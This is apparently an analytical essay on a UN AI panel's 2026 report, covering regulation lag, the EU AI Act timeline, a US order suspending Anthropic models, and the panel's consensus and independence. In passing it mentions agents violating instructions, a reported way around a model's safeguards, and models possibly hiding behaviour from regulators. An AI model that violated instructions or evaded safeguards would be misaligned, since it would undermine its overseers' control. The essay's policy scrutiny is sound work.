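By mid-November, people had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities in 2026, over twice as many as in all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, as Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

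Because the total is much larger, a steady share implies about 1,400 exploited flaws so far in 2026, against fewer than 700 in 2025. These figures do not show that AI helped the attackers, or how much damage they did. They do suggest that the extra flaws are about as useful to attackers as the earlier ones were, and that AI is not mostly adding trivial flaws to the list.

Repairs are a bottleneck too. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found through Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026), VulnCheck counted 217 entries marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so about 4% were marked as fixed. Some repairs may be missing from the ledger, and VulnCheck's review was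 a critical one. Even so, many open-source projects lack Mozilla's paid security engineers and depend on a few volunteers who cannot suddenly do ten times as much work. For these projects, a model that finds flaws faster may bring more risk than protection until someone pays for the repairs.

### Harm to chatbot users and children

In its summary, the Panel says that flattering chatbots have been linked to severe mental health incidents, "including documented deaths". The body of the report is more careful, describing lawsuits that allege chatbots contributed to self-harm and suicide among minors and adults, and a mother's testimony to the US Congress about the death of her 14-year-old son. The deaths are documented, but the chatbots' role in them is mostly still alleged. Courts will decide it case by case, probably over several years. Even a clear verdict would establish responsibility for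 one death without showing how often such harm occurs.

The Panel reports that at least 24% of American adults use chatbots for therapy or companionship, and that studies have found harmful responses in 9% of interactions. It does not say what kind of interactions these were or who judged the responses. If researchers wrote prompts to imitate people in crisis, for example, the 9% would be weak evidence about ordinary conversations. Multiplying the two rates would not give a valid estimate of how many people come to harm, because a harmful response does not always lead to harm, and one person may have thousands of conversations.

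The Panel also cites research in which chatbots reduced loneliness in the short term about as much as human contact did. To find chatbots' overall effect, researchers would need to spend months following similar people who do and don't use them, paying particular attention to those most at risk.

The Panel's figures on child sexual abuse material are more concrete. It cites a UNICEF estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries have had their images manipulated into sexualised deepfakes. It also reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds abuse material online, assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated images and videos in 2025. This count is a minimum because it includes only what analysts found and examined. The Panel says that such material is "increasing exponentially", but a count for a single year cannot show that. The present harm is serious enough to justify action whatever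 the growth rate.

### What incident databases miss

The Panel wants more use of databases of AI incidents, like those run by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. These databases are useful for learning what can go wrong, but much less useful for learning how often it does, because they leave out trouble-free use. The collected user complaints about AI agents have the same limitation. Reports can also increase because journalists have become more interested, even if the technology has not become more dangerous.

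Some harms, such as a gradual loss of trust in news, involve no single incident that someone could report. If AI is reducing work for young people, it does so mainly through reduced hiring, and a graduate who never gets an interview has no specific event to report. Researchers identified 82 deepfakes of public figures in 38 countries in the year to July 2024, but the count does not measure whether any of them changed a vote.

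In other cases, an incident occurs but nobody connects it with AI. A fraud victim, for example, may never learn that a model wrote the messages. Language can also keep incidents from being recorded. The Panel describes how machine translation into Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A patient there harmed by such an error would be unlikely to appear in a database that relies on English-language news.

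Databases also tend to omit near misses, since companies have little reason to publish a failure that hurt nobody. The Panel notes that providers of high-risk AI systems in the European Union will have to report serious incidents, which should help capture those that companies recognise as serious. It also suggests that AI developers give national statistical offices more access to data while protecting privacy. Usage data would supply the missing totals for the big commercial chatbots. For open-weight models running on private computers, statisticians would still have to rely on surveys like the Danish ones.

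## Records of law-making and of the capacity to regulate

The Panel's case that regulation lags behind AI depends mainly on a count of existing rules. Its preliminary report describes the more than 40 types of governance instrument it counts as fragmented, rarely checked for effect and "concentrated at the corporate level". These criticisms are about the quality of the rules and have little to do with how quickly they are made. The Panel does write in its opening chapter that traditional policymaking "has not been able to keep pace", but the only source it cites there is a 2025 project by the AI Alliance Network, *AI horizons: What will AI technologies look like in 10 years?* Judging by its title, the project is a forecast about technology rather than a study of law-making.

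### How the Panel counted 40 instruments

The governance chapter does not list the 40 types or explain how the Panel counted them. The figures in the two sources it cites are counts of other things. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How can we reduce the risks of AI?* is a database of 831 measures against AI risk, such as whistleblower protection, staged releases and watermarks. Researchers took the measures from 13 existing frameworks and sorted them into 4 categories and 23 subcategories. *Preliminary AI Risk Mitigation Taxonomy* (2025), by Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, describes this work as a rapid evidence scan. The other source, *AGILE Index 2025* (2025) by Zeng, Lu and colleagues, compares 40 countries on 43 indicators. The number of indicators fits the description "over 40", but they are measures for comparing countries rather than tools for steering AI.

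The Panel probably made its own list. It writes in its chapter on evidence gaps that it has "inventoried governance instruments across corporate, national and international layers". It also plans a separate brief on these instruments and how to evaluate them, which would be a good place to publish the inventory. Until the Panel publishes it, outsiders can't check the number or tell whether an EU regulation and a company's code of ethics each count as one type.

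The finding that most instruments come from companies has a related problem. The MIT database collects measures that organisations take, so a count that draws on it will include many corporate instruments regardless of what governments do.

### From adopting rules to applying them

*Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) has firmer numbers. Researchers in 135 countries and territories looked for government policies and laws on AI, then for public evidence that governments had acted on them. The data cover November 2023 to September 2025.

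Of the 135 governments, 126 had made some kind of commitment. Where a country had an active framework on a given topic, the researchers found evidence of implementation in 55% of cases (45% in developing countries). Of 215 recent frameworks, 164 were not binding. Only 28 countries had an independent oversight body.

This is good evidence for the Panel's point, made without figures, that writing rules is easier than applying them, but weaker evidence about speed. Adams and colleagues conclude that AI "is accelerating faster than governments can govern it in the public interest" by comparing the share of people who have used generative AI (53%) with the average country's score (35 out of 100), neither of which is a rate. Their data also show governments moving fairly quickly. Since the first edition in 2024, the average number of topics that a country's frameworks cover has risen from 2.5 to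 4.7 in developing countries and from 8.2 to 11.1 in developed countries.

Regulators that don't publish their work also appear inactive in the index. Nor does the index show which instruments work, because a government can implement a rule thoroughly without reducing any harm.

In a foreword to the index, Vilas Dhar, who heads the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, writes that the EU's AI Act accounts for roughly two thirds of the enforceable protections gained since the first edition. That is presumably because the index counts the Act once for each member state. The world's recent progress on binding AI rules therefore depends heavily on one law, and the EU postponed part of it in July 2026.

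### The AI Act and the doubling time

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, 39 months later. If the time horizon of AI agents doubles every seven months, which is METR's long-run average, then over 39 months it grows by a factor of

2^(39/7) ≈ 48

At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the factor for a law that took equally long would be about 1,800.

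These numbers are very weak evidence that law-making is hopeless, because law isn't a quantity that can grow fiftyfold as a time horizon can, and nobody can say how much more law a fiftyfold longer horizon requires. If a company uses AI to rank job applicants, the applicants need much the same protection whether the model can handle two minutes of programming or two weeks. But a new kind of product can make a law obsolete even if the time horizon has hardly changed.

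Lawmakers had to rewrite the EU's AI Act once because the technology had changed. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the original proposal sorted AI systems by risk into unacceptable, high and limited. ChatGPT came out 19 months after the proposal and was hard to fit into this scheme, because people can use a general-purpose model for almost anything. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, added a chapter on general-purpose models before they passed the Act.

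The draft fell behind, but the legislators caught up. The slow process even helped, because a law the EU rushed through in 18 months would have had no such chapter. AI agents may be the next such test, since few were on the market when the legislators finished their text.

### Where the Act stands now

The Act's obligations start in stages, and a 2026 amendment moved the start dates of some later ones. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025 as part of the wider Digital Omnibus package, and the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026.

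The table combines dates from Data Protection Report (2026), Mills's *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (2026), and *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amended text.

| Date | What starts to apply | Earlier date |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices; a duty on AI literacy | unchanged |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; the AI Office's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models | unchanged |
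| 2 December 2026 | Two additional bans | new |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, education, credit and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 |

Job applicants in Europe will thus have waited more than six and a half years after the Act was proposed for its main protections to apply. This wait is better evidence of a lag than figures on doublings, because it is measured in calendar time and concerns a use of AI that is already common.

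The delay has technical and political explanations. Companies that follow the EU's technical standards for high-risk systems are presumed to comply with the Act, but the standards were not ready. Data Protection Report notes that the new dates give the committee time to publish them. This fits the Panel's view that weak measurement holds regulation back, since a standard has to specify what to test and how. The political explanation is that the EU wanted to reduce the burden on European companies. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". Raposo thinks that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, a problem that faster law-making would not fix.

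The amendment rolled back none of the EU rules that already applied, and it lengthened the list of banned practices from eight to ten. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, gained a larger enforcement role. The National Law Review warns companies against treating the amendment as a broad pause. For frontier models, the most relevant change of 2026 was the start of the AI Office's enforcement powers, which took effect on schedule in August.

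The amendment, which mainly gave companies more time, took just over eight months. Changing dates is much easier than writing a new law, but this still shows that the EU's institutions can act quickly when they agree.

### The American order of June 2026

The United States acted much faster in June, without any new law. On 12 June, three days after the launch of Claude Fable 5, the government sent Anthropic an export control directive, citing national security. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Claude Mythos 5, the version for approved organisations, which has fewer safeguards. The directive also covered foreign nationals inside the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff.

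CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, saying it had to do so to ensure compliance. It presumably had no quick way to check its users' nationality. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised other developers to consider whether they need such checks.

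The government allowed the models back in two steps, ending an episode that lasted 18 days. *US clears limited return of Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model* (Nordqvist, 2026) reported that in late June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for more than 100 "trusted" American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. On 1 July, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department had given permission to reactivate both models. In the United Nations transcript of the Panel's launch that day, a reporter said this had happened "last night".

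The US order blocking foreign access to Anthropic's top models is the clearest example of a government moving as fast as AI companies. The government used powers it already had, and the order took effect within hours. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) described it as a reversal of American policy, so officials had also changed their minds quickly.

It is much harder to say whether the order did any good. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed officials had heard of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company said it had seen only verbal evidence of this, that the technique had turned up a few minor, known flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, and outsiders can't judge its account without the government's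 reasons. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in late June that Anthropic had made "significant progress" on the risks. The administration did not publicly explain how it was choosing the trusted organisations.

The order was also crude because export controls restrict who may have a technology, so it covered a Canadian hospital but not an American criminal. Such controls also work only while the developer can cut off access. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, an order on 12 June would have come too late.

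Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". Such a process would need testing like that done in the weeks before the launch, when the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers helped to probe Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. A law could have stated in advance what result would stop a release and who would decide.

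### American and Chinese rules at the end of 2026

In December 2026 the United States still had no federal law written for frontier models. It had voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. The name is misleading because an executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to call AI in general "Super Intelligence", without changing the legal definition (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, November 2026).

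The Accord now has deadlines. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The Accord will have taken about three months to go from signature to auditors, which is quick compared with the AI Act. But the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards. The companies will also hire the auditors themselves, which raises the same doubts about independence as METR's review of Anthropic's risk report. The commitments are voluntary, though the companies have known since June that the government has other ways to make them comply.

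Members of Congress have put forward three stronger proposals, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. All three would leave stronger state laws in place. They differ in how far they go:

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, has no binding federal safety standards.
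- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would make developers get approval before they release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

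Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law. Eighteen months before December 2026, OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5, so a detailed rule written then might fit today's models badly. A power to inspect and block models is much less likely to become outdated, because the regulator can apply it to whatever companies have built by the time it takes effect. The delay would still matter, because nobody would be using that power in the meantime.

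Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined similar legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and a government power to block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but he proposes that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. This would slow AI development to give testers time to catch up.

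*AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they cover. The suspicion is reasonable, because a firm with a large safety staff can comply with such rules more easily than a new rival can, but it isn't a reason to reject the measures. Two of them, evaluators inside the labs and a power to block models, also appear in the proposals before Congress and would restrict Anthropic as much as anyone.

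China has a record of regulating quickly. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect in August 2023, four months after the government published a draft. An agency issued them without a parliamentary process like the EU's. The Next Web's *The UN says AI is moving faster than the rules* reports that China has since restricted humanlike AI agents and that companies had to change consumer products already on sale. These examples make it hard to claim that law always trails the market by years, but they don't show that the Chinese rules reduce harm or cover the dangers the Panel worries about most, such as loss of control.

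### What a regulator can inspect

The Panel argues that most governments lack the people and equipment to check whether companies obey the law. Leading computing power is concentrated in the United States (75%) and China (15%), and private firms produce 91% of notable models. Parts of the supply chain are even more concentrated. A single company has at least 80% of the world market in each of three steps: making the machines that print the most advanced chips (ASML), producing those chips (TSMC) and designing AI chips (NVIDIA).

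National shares of computing power are only a rough guide to a regulator's strength. A cluster's location determines which government can inspect it or order it to shut down, but a company usually owns the cluster and decides what runs on it. The United States hosts three quarters of the total, yet its government still relies heavily on what developers choose to tell it. The figures also leave out clusters that companies and governments keep secret.

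What a regulator can find out depends on its access to the model:

| Access | What the regulator can examine | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| The public service only | Answers to its own prompts, in its own languages | Weights, training data, the developer's test results |
| Downloaded weights | Also the model's internal activations, and how easily its safeguards come off | Usually the training data; how other people use the model |
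| Legal power over the developer | Also internal tests, incident records and staff | Whatever today's methods can't measure |

Most countries have only the first kind of access to the strongest models. A regulator in that position can't look for hidden behaviour inside the model or find out what the developer's own safety tests showed. It can't be sure that the version it tested in March is the one that hospitals use in May. The developer can also withdraw the service. The American order in June applied to any foreign national anywhere, so a foreign regulator halfway through testing Fable 5 would have lost access.

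Open-weight models solve some of these problems, since nobody can revoke a copy that a ministry has already downloaded. But studying a large model takes expensive chips and skilled staff. The Panel writes that even most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff they need. Its source is a 2024 article, which may understate what the best-equipped bodies can now do. Britain's AI Security Institute, for instance, has published detailed tests of many frontier models. But few such bodies exist, and they often depend on the developers' cooperation.

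The third kind of access requires bargaining power. The law firm Cooley notes that the AI Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that place AI on the EU market. Developers accept this because they want European customers. A small country could copy the Act word for word and get no documents, because a developer could stop serving it. Dhar makes this argument about the global South in general. He writes that Peru has one of the most comprehensive binding AI laws in the region, but that such countries must regulate technologies they depend on and can't yet replace. In the *Global Index on Responsible AI*, binding rules made up 22% of the cases with a framework in developing countries and 58% in developed ones.

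The Panel adds that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions of AI governance. That figure, about 60% of the UN's members, comes from a 2025 report by the UN's trade and development body, so it predates the Global Dialogue. Joining those discussions would give a country some influence over international standards, but it would not give the country access to anyone's AI models.

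Dependence on foreign companies can also leave businesses with legal duties they can't fulfil. Mills explains that under the AI Act, a business that repurposes someone else's AI system for a high-risk use takes on the obligations of a provider. A small firm that builds a hiring tool on an American model could therefore be responsible for a system whose inner workings it has never seen. It would have to get information about them from the developer by contract, and it might not be able to.

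Governments can still check how AI works locally. Anyone who speaks Tigrinya can test whether a chatbot gives safe medical advice in that language, and developers in California probably won't. The Panel reports that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data, and that safeguards may miss local forms of misuse, such as a mobile-money scam in East Africa. A health ministry could find such faults with ordinary access and a few good testers. But ordinary access isn't enough for a regulator to properly assess rarer and more dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack.

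Governments could also start by regulating their own use of AI, where foreign companies are not an obstacle. Adams and colleagues found that only 18% of countries require public bodies to disclose the algorithmic systems they use. They also found credible evidence in 35 countries that the government had used AI in ways that pose unacceptable risks to rights, a category that includes mass surveillance. For people in those countries, the main problem may be that the government responsible for regulating AI is also using it.

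### Does the law need to keep up?

The Next Web says "the obvious objection" is that governments are doing something. The objection can be taken further, because much of the law that governs AI doesn't mention it. Fraud is illegal even when an AI writes the message. Families who blame a chatbot for a death can already sue the company. European data protection law covers personal data in AI systems, and a diagnostic program has to meet the rules for medical devices. The American order of June also relied on existing powers. Counts of AI-specific laws, including the Panel's inventory and the *Global Index on Responsible AI*, leave out most of this and so make AI look less regulated than it is.

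A large weakness of existing law is that it mostly works after the damage is done. In its discussion of deepfakes in elections, the Panel suggests that many frameworks are better at responding to harm than at preventing it. A lawsuit can compensate a family and scare other companies into being more careful, but it can't do much about harm that is too large to compensate or that nobody can trace to a particular model. General law also doesn't usually entitle a regulator to see safety test results before a release.

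Some rules also become outdated faster than others. A duty to report serious incidents or compensate people for damage can stay the same for decades while the technology changes completely, but rules with a technical threshold become outdated much sooner. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Since then, developers have increasingly improved their models' answers by using more computing power after training, which this threshold doesn't count. The legislators anticipated such changes and allowed the Commission to update the threshold without a new law.

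The claim that regulation lags is therefore too broad. Rules about responsibility and compensation lose little by lagging behind the technology, provided courts apply them. A lag matters most for decisions that depend on what the newest models can do, such as whether a company may release one. In the United States, those decisions still rest on company policy and improvised orders. The EU's AI Office has had enforcement powers only since August 2026, too recently to judge how well it uses them.

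### Companies and political will

The Manushya Foundation, a human rights organisation, thinks the Panel has the wrong explanation. In a statement on the preliminary report, it argues that the evidence has been there all along but the "political will" to act on it is missing. It says the Panel documents how a few firms accumulate wealth and computing power but avoids the question of who owns them. It also argues that the Panel's comparisons between countries hide a more important divide between the owners of AI and everyone else. The foundation expects companies to keep building chatbots that exploit loneliness as long as they are profitable, whatever age-check rules governments adopt.

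The record of 2026 supports the point about political will to some extent. Both the EU and the American government had plenty of warnings. The EU had passed a law and set a date for its high-risk rules, but then moved it. The American government showed in June that it could stop a model within hours, yet in December it was still relying on voluntary commitments.

But the foundation goes too far in saying that evidence was never lacking. The EU's standards were late partly because good tests for AI systems are difficult to write, and nobody has shown which of the Panel's 40 types of instrument work. Public ownership would not solve the technical problems either, because a publicly owned model could still violate its instructions and could be just as hard for foreign regulators to inspect.

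In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) criticises the Panel for warning that a handful of firms control AI while favouring its rapid spread to poorer countries, which requires investment from those same firms. A country can pay a local company to build a data centre and still depend on NVIDIA's chips, Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud services and OpenAI's models. McNeil has the same worry about the Global Fund on AI, which Guterres has proposed and the Panel says "may help". If technology companies supply the fund's money, computing power or models, it could deepen the dependence it is supposed to reduce.

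The Panel's mandate forbids it to recommend breaking up companies or taking control of their computing power, but the Panel does mention uncontroversial remedies, including the Global Fund, local data centres and cheaper access for local developers. Readers could easily conclude that these are the only options. The Panel could correct this without recommending anything, by also reviewing the evidence on competition law and public ownership.

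McNeil's warning also suggests judging the fund by what it pays for. If it pays for subscriptions to American models, the countries it helps will be able to use more AI without understanding any better how it works. If it pays for testers, publicly controlled chips and open-weight models to run on them, those countries' regulators will at least have models they can examine.

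## Expert agreement and how the panel reached it

Few officials will read the studies behind the preliminary report, so most will rely on the fact that 40 experts from 37 countries agreed on it. Maria Ressa told the General Assembly in June that this agreement "is itself the message". How much the agreement adds to the evidence depends on how the members reached it and what they agreed to.

### Four months of work

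The Panel first met on 3 March and published its report on 1 July. According to the report on the United Nations site, the work took "three months", which probably excludes the last weeks of production. The newest dated item in its reference list is a news story from 1 June, which would explain why the report does not cover the general launch of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. The members met in person once, for three days, and held over 60 meetings online. They wrote the text in about six weeks.

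Yoshua Bengio described the process to the General Assembly on 19 June, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). Members ranked seven topics and joined the working group where they felt most useful. Each group had a volunteer who kept it on schedule but had no extra say. Every member could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. At the in-person meeting in Madrid in April, the members set up a small editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, to make urgent decisions about the text.

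The Panel describes no outside review of the draft, though Bengio told the Assembly that the Panel might later set up a way to consult other experts. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, therefore overstated the checking when he called the realities in the report "independently verified" in the UN press release. Many of the studies the report cites had been peer reviewed, but there is no sign that anyone independent checked how the Panel interpreted them.

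If each of the 40 members joined one group, the average group had about six people. For a finding on economics, for example, the other 34 members would then have agreed largely because they trusted those six. Ressa, a journalist, told reporters that she had learned a lot from an economist on the Panel. Dividing the work this way is sensible, but it means that far fewer than 40 specialists in the relevant field support any one finding.

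### Is it the minimum that all 40 accept?

According to the United Nations transcript of the launch, Ressa called the report "the minimum we all agree on". The disclaimer describes only "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning "unanimous", and does not require members to endorse every point. Some members may therefore disagree with parts of the report.

Ressa also said that a group like this builds "toward the center", which is different from a minimum. If every member could veto every sentence, each warning would be only as strong as the least worried member would accept. If broad agreement is enough, the text ends up near the middle, and some members will think it too alarming. The disclaimer fits broad agreement better than a veto. For members who are more worried than average, as both co-chairs seem to be, the report is still a floor. The same process would also have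 toned down claims about the benefits of AI, so the report could equally understate the benefits members hope for.

Vague wording makes agreement easier. Someone could sign the warning that the gap in risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" whether they put the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand or one in two. The AI Panel has no scale that assigns probabilities to such words, unlike the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, which uses "likely" to mean a probability of at least 66%.

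Ressa told the Assembly that any member who cannot support a formulation can put that on record, and that this dissent "stays visible". The published report contains no dissenting note, though any dissent may be visible to the other members. The European Union had asked at the same meeting how the report would show scientific disagreements, and the Panel's description of its mandate includes documenting them.

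Agreement is also better evidence when people reach it separately. If n people make a judgement and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, their combined view is worth about as much as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

people whose errors are unrelated. For 40 people and a correlation of 0.2, this comes to about 4.5. Nobody has measured the correlation for the Panel, but its members read many of the same papers and discussed them for weeks, so it is unlikely to be close to zero.

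The members come from rival countries and very different professions. Ressa said that national differences were not the hardest part, and a governance centre in Shanghai considers the quick consensus one of the report's main achievements (Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026)). Chinese, Russian and American scientists accepted the same text, so national politics probably did not determine its content. The scientists could still share a mistake from the studies they all relied on.

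### Comparison with climate science

According to Oweke, an IPCC assessment cycle lasts six to seven years, and a cycle at the IPCC's biodiversity counterpart lasts three. Outside experts comment on the first IPCC draft, experts and governments comment on the second, and governments then approve the summary line by line. In both bodies, a plenary of all member states sets the rules on conflicts of interest, decisions and report preparation. Governments could not agree on detailed rules for the AI Panel, so its members had to work out their procedures while writing the report.

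The AI Panel has some independence because governments don't approve its report. At the launch, Bengio said that truth gets distorted when people mix it with preferences, and gave the "political wrangling" over the IPCC's summary as an example. But a government can't easily dismiss a text that its own delegates have approved line by line. The United States voted against appointing the AI Panel and has not accepted any part of its report.

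The IPCC's six-year cycle would be too slow for AI. A cycle ending in July 2026 would have begun in mid-2020, more than two years before ChatGPT came out. But outside review doesn't have to take years. A few dozen reviewers would probably have caught most of the report's slips in two or three weeks.

*Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) drew lessons from earlier bodies while governments were still negotiating, and offered a middle way. The full text, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), provides for notes of dissenting opinions. An advisory council would aim for consensus on the final report but could approve it by a two-thirds majority. The council could also amend the wording by the same majority, which might win political support but would bring back some of the wrangling that Bengio wanted to avoid. The notes of dissent would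 avoid this problem, and the Panel could adopt them on its own.

### A second report with the same chair

Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which reached similar conclusions a few months earlier. It began at the AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, with experts from 30 countries, the EU and the UN (Bengio, *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*). The first full edition involved 96 experts and had support from the British government (Mila, *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety*, 2025).

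The Panel cites the 2026 edition at least seven times, under two entries in its reference list. It draws on that edition for the evidence dilemma, the statement that assurance of safety largely depends on developers' goodwill, and part of its criticism of existing governance instruments. Ressa told the Assembly that the Panel had "relied upon" the earlier report's synthesis. The people involved in the two reports also overlap. Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded, says several members of its community contributed to the Panel's report.

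On those points the two reports share some of the same evidence, so they are not independent confirmations. The Panel's agreement still has some value as a review, because its members could have rejected the earlier conclusions. The agreement also covers subjects well beyond safety, such as farming, languages and children's rights. But METR and Epoch AI finding similar trends with different methods is stronger evidence that capabilities are growing fast than two panels citing such results.

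The reference list also includes work by at least nine of the 40 members. This is normal for a panel of leading researchers, since leaving out their work would make the report worse, but it is another reason to have outsiders check the selection of sources.

### Whether the Panel showed its independence

A week after the launch, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued that the Panel had not established its independence from either industry or governments. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) stress that they have no evidence of capture, but object that readers cannot check for it. The Panel's report names its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gives no amounts or conditions. It does not explain how members settle disagreements or choose priorities. The Panel also criticises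 developers for assessing themselves, but relies on evidence from developers or groups close to them.

The strongest argument concerns members' interests. By Oweke's count, four of the 40 members work mainly for big American technology companies. Members must disclose such conflicts, but the report includes no individual declarations. Tucker and colleagues compare this with the practice of other bodies. The EU's scientific panel on AI, which advises on the AI Act, also has written rules (European Union, 2025).

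| Body | How it handles experts' interests |
|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Publishes each expert's declaration in a searchable database |
| World Health Organization | Discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports |
| IPCC | Has a standing committee review confidential declarations |
| EU scientific panel on AI | Requires declarations that also cover close family, and updates when circumstances change |
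| UN Panel on AI | Requires disclosure, but its report contains no declarations |

One of the Panel's safeguards is each member's promise not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. The promise covers conduct and does not reveal a member's shares or research grants. When the EU asked how the Panel manages conflicts of interest in practice, Ressa's closing reply covered the balanced membership, service in a personal capacity, collective drafting and continued contact with every region. She did not mention any rule for when a member must step aside.

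As another safeguard, the three people from the United Nations University who helped to edit and draft the report answer to the Panel on its content. Gill heads the secretariat and also runs the UN's digital office. According to Oweke, governments had not wanted to give that office the job, and UN agencies compete for mandates and money in this field. The report also lists nine rapporteurs from UN bodies, including UNESCO and the ITU, but its note on the drafters' independence does not cover them.

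Some of the other criticisms are weaker. Tucker and colleagues cite the doubling time for the length of tasks agents can complete as an example of evidence from developers or groups close to them, but it comes from METR, a non-profit. The Panel's text box on Claude Mythos Preview, which relies largely on Anthropic's own reports, would have been a better example. Tucker and colleagues also say that the Panel emphasises frontier AI and catastrophic risk over existing harms. This criticism fits the co-chairs' statements better than the report, most of which is about topics such as concentrated power, neglected languages, disinformation and children's rights.

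The critics disclosed that one of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the advisory body that proposed the Panel, and that their publisher has received money from the Omidyar Network. The Panel could likewise disclose its members' interests so that readers can take them into account. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* warns that allegations of bias can undermine a report, no matter how competent the panel that wrote it.

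### Slips of haste

Several sentences in the executive summary don't match the body of the report:

- The summary says that AI systems in automated chemistry labs have shown "more than a tenfold increase in the speed of materials discovery". The body says that such labs collected more than ten times as much data. A lab can measure ten times as many samples per hour without finding ten times as many useful materials.
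- The summary says that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. The body gives roughly 60%, for the United States only, and compares 2018 with 1940. The study behind the figure covers 1940 to 2018, so the body has the right year.
- The summary says that governance instruments are concentrated "among a few corporations". The body says "at the corporate level", which could mean thousands of companies.

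Some of the references are wrong or weak. The Panel cites the European Convention on Human Rights, a 1950 treaty, for a statement about what governments need to govern AI. For gains from well-designed AI tools in schools, it cites a 2017 study of a programme that gave children laptops. The Panel says "AI developers" generate 75% of their new code with AI, but its source is a blog post by Google's chief executive, so the figure is self-reported and covers only Google. At least 15 works appear more than once among the 386 references, so the Panel drew on fewer sources than that total suggests.

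None of these slips affects the main warning. The figures for time horizons and benchmarks match their sources closely enough, and the evidence that agents violate instructions does not depend on the faulty references. The first two slips make AI sound more beneficial than the evidence shows, so they don't suggest an attempt to alarm people. The third matters a little more because it exaggerates how few companies set the rules. Together they show that nobody checked the summary carefully against the body, which is a good reason to look up any figure in the report before using it.

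### Where economists disagree

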